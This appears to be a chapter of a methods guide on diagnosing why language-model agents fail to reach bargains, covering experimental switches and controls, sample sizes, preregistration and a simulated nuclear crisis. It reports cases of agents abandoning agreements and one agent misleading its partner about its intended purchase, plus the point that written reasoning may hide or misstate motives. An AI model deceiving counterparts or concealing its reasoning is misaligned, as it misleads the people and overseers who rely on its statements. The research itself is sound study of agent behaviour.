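The main games also offer some indirect evidence about spite. In 864 of them, the buyer could name its own price, and it almost always offered the seller $1,000 or nothing for a machine worth at least $10,000. Refusing would have cost the seller very little and the buyer a great deal, yet all 864 games ended in a sale. A strongly hostile seller, or one that insisted on a fair share, would have refused at least some of these offers. But these sellers were told to maximise profit, and only two models took part.

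The instruction telling B to maximise its own points matters more for residual breakdown than it did for investment. If B fights after an offer of 30 points only when the prompt omits this instruction, it probably understands the game but wants something else. If B fights equally often with and without the instruction, it may be incompetent, or it may have a preference strong enough to override the instruction. The tests that vary A's losses can then help distinguish between these two explanations.

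### When rejections are part of good play

An agent whose offers often fail may still be bargaining well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Each player could propose three trades per game.

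The researchers compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a program they wrote for the game. The program, a Bayesian agent, kept a probability for each set of values the other players might have and updated those probabilities after every response. It always proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player.

| Players | Share of the maximum possible gain | Typical proposals |
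|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; often rejected |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People offer roughly equal numbers of chips; GPT-4o gives more than it asks for and is usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Give more than they ask for |

The most successful players had many proposals rejected, while GPT-4o reached agreement more easily and earned less. An experimenter who treated every rejection as a failure would have ranked GPT-4o above players that earned more. Qian and colleagues left rejected proposals out of their analysis of mistakes because a rejected proposal might be an error or a deliberate signal.

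A rejection in this game uses up only one turn and reveals something about the other players' values. In the running example, a rejection causes a fight, and A learns nothing more from it once A knows B's cost. In games with several rounds, the experimenter should count final breakdowns and ignore rejections along the way. The Bayesian agents also had an advantage because they assumed that the others would accept any profitable trade, which was true in groups of Bayesian agents. They might do badly against people who refuse lopsided trades.

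### When a switch cures incompetence

The experimenter can mistake incompetence for hostility. They can also make the reverse error and conclude that a switch removed an obstacle when it made the game easier to play.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 games that show how this could happen. (This Yao is not the lead researcher of the contract study.) Two agents bought wood, stone and gold from a shared supply to complete private projects. In each of four rounds, both agents could send up to five messages before submitting their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of any resource than the supply contained, both got nothing.

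The agents overdrew the supply in 15.7% of rounds. A language model judge read the transcripts and labelled 41.7% of the overdrawn rounds as abandoned agreements. Holding the agents to what they had said would have prevented most of these failures, so an experimenter who added enforcement might well diagnose a commitment problem.

A commitment problem requires someone to gain by breaking the deal, though, and often nobody could. When an agreement uses up the whole supply and the partner keeps to it, an agent can't gain by taking more. In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. The partner agreed and bought its share. The first agent then recalculated its purchase from scratch, without mentioning its proposal in its private reasoning, and bought all 10 wood. The two purchases came to 12 wood when only 10 were available, so both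 agents got nothing.

Other cases were more deliberate. One agent wrote privately that its partner had lied in the previous round, told the partner it was leaning towards one resource, and then bought another. The judge's label covers both kinds of case, as well as plans that one agent announced and the other never accepted. Yao, Zou and Hawkins leave separating misunderstandings from rational cheating to later work. The 41.7% figure therefore can't be read as the share of failures caused by forgetfulness.

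Revealing private information helped the agents understand each other's needs much better but hardly affected these failures. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, the researchers put both agents' projects in both prompts. The judge found incompatible beliefs about the situation in 1.0% of rounds, compared with 37.5% between these models before the change. Abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

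Each switch needs a control that gives the agents the same help without removing the obstacle. In the running example, these could be:

| Switch | What else it might fix | Control | What rational players would do in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A can't weigh two possible costs against each other | Print A's average payoff from each offer, without revealing B's cost | Still fight in 40% of games |
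| Enforcement | A loses track of what it offered | Repeat the offer just before A's last decision, and keep it unless A changes it | Still fight in every game |
| Divisibility | The payment field gives A the idea of compensating B | Allow payments of no more than 5 points | Still fight in every game |

Each row assumes that the other two switches are on.

For the information switch, suppose A's arithmetic is unreliable. When A doesn't know B's cost, it offers 5 points in a third of games and 10 in the rest. Every B refuses 5 and a low-cost B refuses 10, so 60% of games break down. As a control, the experimenter prints the average payoffs. If this stops A from ever offering 5, the breakdown rate falls to 40%, and revealing B's cost then brings it to zero. Private information therefore causes only 40 of the 60 percentage points, but without the control the experimenter would have attributed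 all 60 to it. The version of *TERMS-Bench* that gives agents the correct probabilities is a similar control.

In the enforcement control, A can keep its promise by doing nothing. A will leave the offer alone if it has forgotten the promise, but will still cut the payment if it is opportunistic. In games with free conversation, the program could remind both agents of the agreed terms before they act and tell them that the terms aren't binding. If that prevents as many failures as real enforcement, the agents mainly needed to be reminded of the terms.

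A reminder might also work by making an agent feel obliged to keep its word. To check this, the experimenter can compare the reminder's effect in games where the agent would gain by breaking the agreement and games where it wouldn't. If the reminder helps only when the agent has nothing to gain by breaking the agreement, it is probably correcting mistakes. If it also helps when the agent would gain, it is probably changing what the agent is willing to do.

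With the limited payment, A can offer compensation, but never enough for a rational B to accept. If fights still become less common, the agents are responding to the gesture or to the wording of the prompt. An experimenter who uses lotteries can similarly cap B's chance of winning at 5%.

### What written reasoning can show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often seems to explain a breakdown. Yao, Zou and Hawkins used it to find the agent that ignored its own proposal. In another of their games, an agent that had offered to take 6 stone decided to take all 10, because that would earn it 27 points. In its private reasoning, the agent claimed that its partner could still get the stone it needed, although none would be left. The extra points may have tempted the agent, but the reasoning also contains a plain error about the supply. From the public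 messages alone, the agent's behavior would have looked like simple greed.

This text may leave out or misstate whatever determined the choice, and it is better evidence for some explanations than for others. If B writes that a fight is worth 50 points and then refuses 30, the refusal is consistent with that mistaken estimate. If B never mentions wanting to hurt A, that is much weaker evidence that it doesn't want to, because developers may have trained the model not to write such things. An agent may also give a fairness argument because it sounds acceptable.

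People and models don't always agree on what the text shows, either. Yao, Zou and Hawkins compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators on 40 rounds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.63 for abandoned agreements, 0.53 for incompatible beliefs and 0.30 for recovery from a misunderstanding, and the researchers treat the labels as exploratory. Even the 0.63 is uncertain, because people marked only eight of the 40 rounds as abandoned agreements. Sometimes there is no usable text to judge, as with many of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches in the catering study.

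Asking agents for their reasoning can change the behaviour that the reasoning is supposed to explain. In a small test with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Yao, Zou and Hawkins told agents to think actively about the other side's goals. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. The experimenter should therefore ask for reasoning in the same way in every cell, or not at all.

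The experimenter can most safely use the text to choose the next experiment. If B writes that the program might not pay, the experimenter can credit the payment to B's score as soon as B gives up its early chance to fight. If B writes that a fight is worth 50 points, the experimenter can state the correct figure in the prompt. If B writes that A deserves to lose, the experimenter can change how much A would lose and see whether B's lowest acceptable offer changes too.

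## Sizing, analysing and reporting the study

Suppose a switch cuts the true breakdown rate from 40% to 20%. With ten games per cell, a typical result would be four breakdowns against two. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the experimenter would usually miss the effect.

### How many games to play

By convention, a study should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect when the switch does nothing, and at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The second figure is the study's power. For breakdown rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent games per cell is roughly

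n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 40% and 20%, this gives (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04 = 81.1, so each cell needs 82 games. Detecting a difference between 40% and 30% takes about 356 games per cell, while detecting the information switch's predicted effect, a difference between 40% and zero, takes about 15. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a similar formula.

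Detecting an interaction takes more games than detecting a simple difference between two cells. Suppose enforcement cuts breakdowns by 40 percentage points when payments are allowed and by 20 when they aren't. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 20 points. Its estimate contains the sampling error of four cells instead of two, so it needs about twice as many games per cell. That means roughly 160 per cell, or 640 in total, compared with a total of 164 for the simple comparison. If agents play as theory predicts, the interactions in the running example are far larger than 20 points, and a small study will be enough to detect them.

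A cell can show no breakdowns in 60 games even if its true breakdown rate is several percent. A run of 60 games without a breakdown only just rules out a true rate of 5% at the 5% significance level, since that rate would produce such a run 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). It can't rule out a rate of 4%, which would produce one 8.6% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 games. An experimenter who wants to claim that breakdowns don't occur with all three switches on should therefore run extra games in that cell.

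### Why repeated runs of one prompt are not independent

All of these numbers hold only if the games are independent, and 82 runs of one prompt are not. Those runs show precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but very little about how it would respond to the same dispute worded differently.

In a hypothetical study, eight scenarios are each played ten times. Three break down every time and the other five never do. Treating the 80 games as independent gives a breakdown rate of 38%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 48%. But the repeats add no information, so the effective sample is eight scenarios, three of which broke down, and the interval runs from 14% to 69%.

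Most real data fall between this extreme and full independence. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the problem on standard tests of language models. When several questions were about the same passage of text, the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one. For maths problems translated into several languages, which resemble several wordings of one scenario, it was 1.9 times the naive one. When the standard error is three times as large, a study needs nine times as much data for the same precision. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

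Repeats still help because they average out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, playing each scenario twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and playing it six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so once each scenario has a few runs, adding new scenarios is more useful than adding repeats.

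Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it give its most likely answer every time, doesn't help either. In a similar example, Miller shows that this triples the variation between questions, because the model is now always right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. A temperature of zero also changes the behaviour under study.

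#### Matching scenarios across cells

The experimenter can recover some precision by playing the same scenarios in every cell. In the running example, one scenario might describe a block of processor time and another a night's use of a database, and some might double or triple the payoffs. B's cost in each scenario stays the same across cells. The experimenter then compares cells scenario by scenario, so a story that always confuses the agents affects both sides of the comparison equally. If the results of two cells correlate at 0.5 across scenarios, matching halves the variance of the difference.

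Each scenario should also use one of at least two wordings, spread evenly across the stories and payoffs. If a switch works under only one wording, the average effect will not match the effect under any of them.

A sign-flip test suits this design. For each scenario, the experimenter subtracts the breakdown rate in one cell from the rate in the other. If the switch did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program flips the signs at random thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of these runs in which the total is at least as far from zero as the real total. Five scenarios give 32 patterns of signs, so even if all five differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. A study therefore needs at least six scenarios to reach the 5% level.

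To calculate the interval, the program draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the games of each drawn scenario together, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Yao and colleagues tested their contracts this way, treating all the scenarios from one line of business as a single unit.

### What to fix before the first game

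Running one more version of a game takes seconds and costs cents, which makes it easy to keep adjusting a study until it gives the expected answer. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether mentioning an arbitrary number beforehand pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 versions of the experiment that differed in the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong pull, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

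Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, limits this freedom. For a study of bargaining breakdowns, the plan should contain:

- the cells, the scenarios and the number of games, so that nobody stops early because the results look good
- the full text of every prompt, the exact model versions and their settings
- the predicted breakdown rate in each cell
- what happens to refusals and invalid replies, including how many times the program tries again
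- the rule for naming a cause
- how many prompts and models the experimenter tried in the pilot, and what the results were.

A safety filter may trigger refusals over the word "fight" more often in one cell than in another, and dropping those games would leave the cells with different scenarios. The experimenter can report the results twice, once excluding refusals and once counting them as breakdowns. If the conclusions differ, the filter is contributing to the result.

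The plan also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Testing three switches on each of three models makes nine tests. If no switch had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction deals with this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on.

An easy further precaution is to run the same cell twice and compare the two runs as if a switch had changed between them. If the analysis finds an effect, either the analysis is flawed or the model's behaviour changed between runs.

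### Checking that the switches worked

When a switch has no effect, the obstacle may have been harmless, or the agents may not have noticed that it was gone. Fresh copies of the agents can read the prompt and answer a question about each switch:

| Switch | Question | Sign in the games themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Information | To A: what would a fight cost B? | A offers more to a low-cost B than to a high-cost B |
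| Enforcement | To B: if you wait, how likely is it that you will get what A offered? | B waits more often after the same offer |
| Divisibility | To A: may you pay B for the prize? | A uses the payment field |

If only half of the copies of B believe that the program will carry out the offer, the experimenter has tested a weak form of enforcement, and a small effect is little evidence about commitment. The experimenter should then rewrite the sentence about enforcement and run the cell again as a new study. The experimenter should also keep the games in which agents answered wrongly. An agent that misunderstands the rules in one cell may understand them in another, so the games left after dropping these would no longer be comparable across cells.

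### A diagnosis from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three models, X, Y and Z, each play against a copy of themselves, with one copy as A and the other as B. There are 100 separately written scenarios, 40 with a low-cost B and 60 with a high-cost B, and each model plays every scenario once per cell. The five cells are the ones recommended for a small budget. The experimenter also runs one control, in which the program repeats A's offer just before A's last decision but doesn't make the offer binding.

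| Breakdowns per 100 games | Predicted | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All switches off | 100 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| All switches on | 0 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Only information off | 40 | 38 | 66 | 41 |
| Only enforcement off | 100 | 93 | 96 | 36 |
| Only divisibility off | 100 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| Control: enforcement off, offer repeated | 100 | 92 | 95 | 5 |

Under the plan, an obstacle would count as a cause if turning off its switch alone raised the breakdown rate and the whole 95% interval for the increase was above 10 percentage points. It would no longer count if the control for its switch brought the rate back to within 10 points of the rate in the cell with all switches on. The breakdowns left with all switches on would need their own explanation if the lower end of the interval for their rate was above 5%.

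**Model X** follows the prediction. Compared with the cell where all switches are on, breakdowns rise by 37 points without disclosure (interval 27 to 47), by 92 without enforcement (87 to 97) and by 96 without payments (92 to 100). Repeating the offer hardly helps, so X has a real commitment problem when it plays itself. The verdicts on private information and indivisibility are provisional until the experimenter runs their controls, printed payoffs and capped payments, which are the next tests. X had one breakdown with all switches on, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

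**Model Y** also responds to every switch, but 30% of its games break down even with all three on (interval 22% to 40%). In 27 of those 30 games, A offered a high-cost B 15 points, and B refused and fought, which yields 10 on average. Most of these breakdowns therefore come from B's refusals, not A's offers. Disbelief probably doesn't explain the refusals, because 97 of 100 fresh copies of B expected the program to award the points. The three obstacles explain most of Y's failures, and the cause of the rest is unknown. It would be premature to call Y hostile. The next test is the set of choices that separates hostility from incompetence, starting with the offer of 61 points.

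**Model Z** would be the easiest to misread. Turning off enforcement raises its breakdown rate by 33 points (interval 23 to 43), and without the control the experimenter would have diagnosed a commitment problem. In the control, just repeating the offer brings the rate down to 5%. Binding terms prevent only 2 more breakdowns per 100 games than repeating the offer does, with an interval from 3 fewer to 7 more. That interval lies inside the 10-point limit, so enforcement doesn't count as the remedy.

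In 33 of the 36 breakdowns, B waited, and A then entered a payment of zero for a low-cost B, which fought. An A that wanted to exploit B would have paid 5 points and kept 95, since the late fight was worth only 70, so forgetting explains these breakdowns better than greed does. The reminder might also have worked by making A treat its offer as binding. The next test is therefore a version in which strength doesn't shift and A has nothing to gain by changing its terms. If the reminder prevents breakdowns there too, Z was probably losing track of what it had offered.

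### A diagnosis belongs to a pairing

The verdict on Z holds only when Z plays itself. Suppose X and Z now play each other with enforcement off. Their earlier games suggest the following results:

| A | B | Likely result with enforcement off |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | B distrusts the offer and fights at once |
| Z | Z | B waits, and about a third of games end in a late fight |
| X | Z | B waits, A cuts the payment to the least B will accept, and almost nobody fights |
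| Z | X | B distrusts the offer and fights at once |

A company that uses Z might read that its model has no commitment problem. But if its supplier uses X, every negotiation could end in a deal that gives the company almost nothing. If the roles are reversed, most negotiations would fail. The company would need enforcement in either case.

Results with real models depend on the game in a similar way. Erdogan and colleagues also had different models bargain with each other, using a score that rewards even splits and counts failed negotiations as zero. Between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised the score by 59.9 points when there was little to gain from a deal and lowered it by 25.4 when there was a lot. The models, rules and disclosure levels were the same in both markets, so a study of only one would have found either that full disclosure helps this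 pair or that it hurts.

A report should therefore state, with each verdict, the exact versions of both models, the role each one played, the prompts and the payoffs. The first verdict above would then read, "When X plays both sides under these prompts and payoffs, the lack of enforcement causes breakdowns." If another model judged the transcripts, the report should describe it separately from the players, as recommended in the GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural research. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces the checklist in full.

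Models also go out of date quickly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that the experimenter can't tune the prompts to it. The registration includes a rule precise enough for an outsider to tell which new release qualifies. But a new model also makes a new pair of agents, so if the pattern disappears, the original diagnosis may still have been right for the original pair.

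### From a small game to a simulated crisis

If models that fail in the running example also fail in a richer setting, the obstacle that stopped them in the running example is a sensible one to remove first. Success in the running example is weaker evidence about the richer setting, because two agents that agree when the only question is a payment may still fail when they have to discover what they are bargaining about and keep track of it over many turns. The best way to find out is to build the switches into the richer setting.

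Payne (2026) offers a good candidate in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games based on seven crisis scenarios. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for up to 40.

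Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of its six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. If each game is treated as independent, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06 for each change. The evidence for a shift in GPT-5.2's conduct looks stronger, since its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. But the games with deadlines used four scenarios and the games without them used three others, so the deadline was never the only difference. In one of the four, each leader was told that defeat would mean the end of its government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate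 them.

The simulation compares models and wasn't designed to separate the causes of failed bargaining. It also lacks an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting, which any such study needs. One side gains territory only when the other loses it. Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But under these rules, a concession tends to lose ground and gains nothing in return, so a rational player with no ill will might never make one either.

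The experimenter would first have to add a surplus. In the scenario about a mining concession, the winner could get 100 points, each side could lose up to 20 points for forces destroyed, and both could have the option of stopping by agreement. The three switches would then have something to act on:

| Switch | In the simulation now | With the switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Accidents sometimes make an action more aggressive than intended, and only the side that acted knows | The program tells both sides about every accident |
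| Enforcement | An announced intention binds nobody, and the rival sees it only after both have acted | Both sides can sign terms before acting, and the program blocks any action that breaks them |
| Divisibility | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins the whole concession | The sides can divide the concession or pay for it |

The information switch could matter a good deal, since 86% of the games included an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a lower level and an accident raised it, so the records should list the chosen level and the outcome separately. The enforcement switch takes more work. Making the announcements binding wouldn't be enough, because the other side can't see them in time to respond. Two of the scenarios also describe one power as rising, but under the rules each side's forces change only through combat losses. To create a commitment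 problem like the one in the running example, the program would have to make the rising side stronger on a schedule that both sides know.

The pairing would matter here as well. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude against Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack and finished in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 against itself ran for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each result comes from a single game. Running the five cells for one pairing, with 82 games in each, would take 410 games, almost 20 times as many as Payne played. Those games would need far more than seven scenarios to count as independent.
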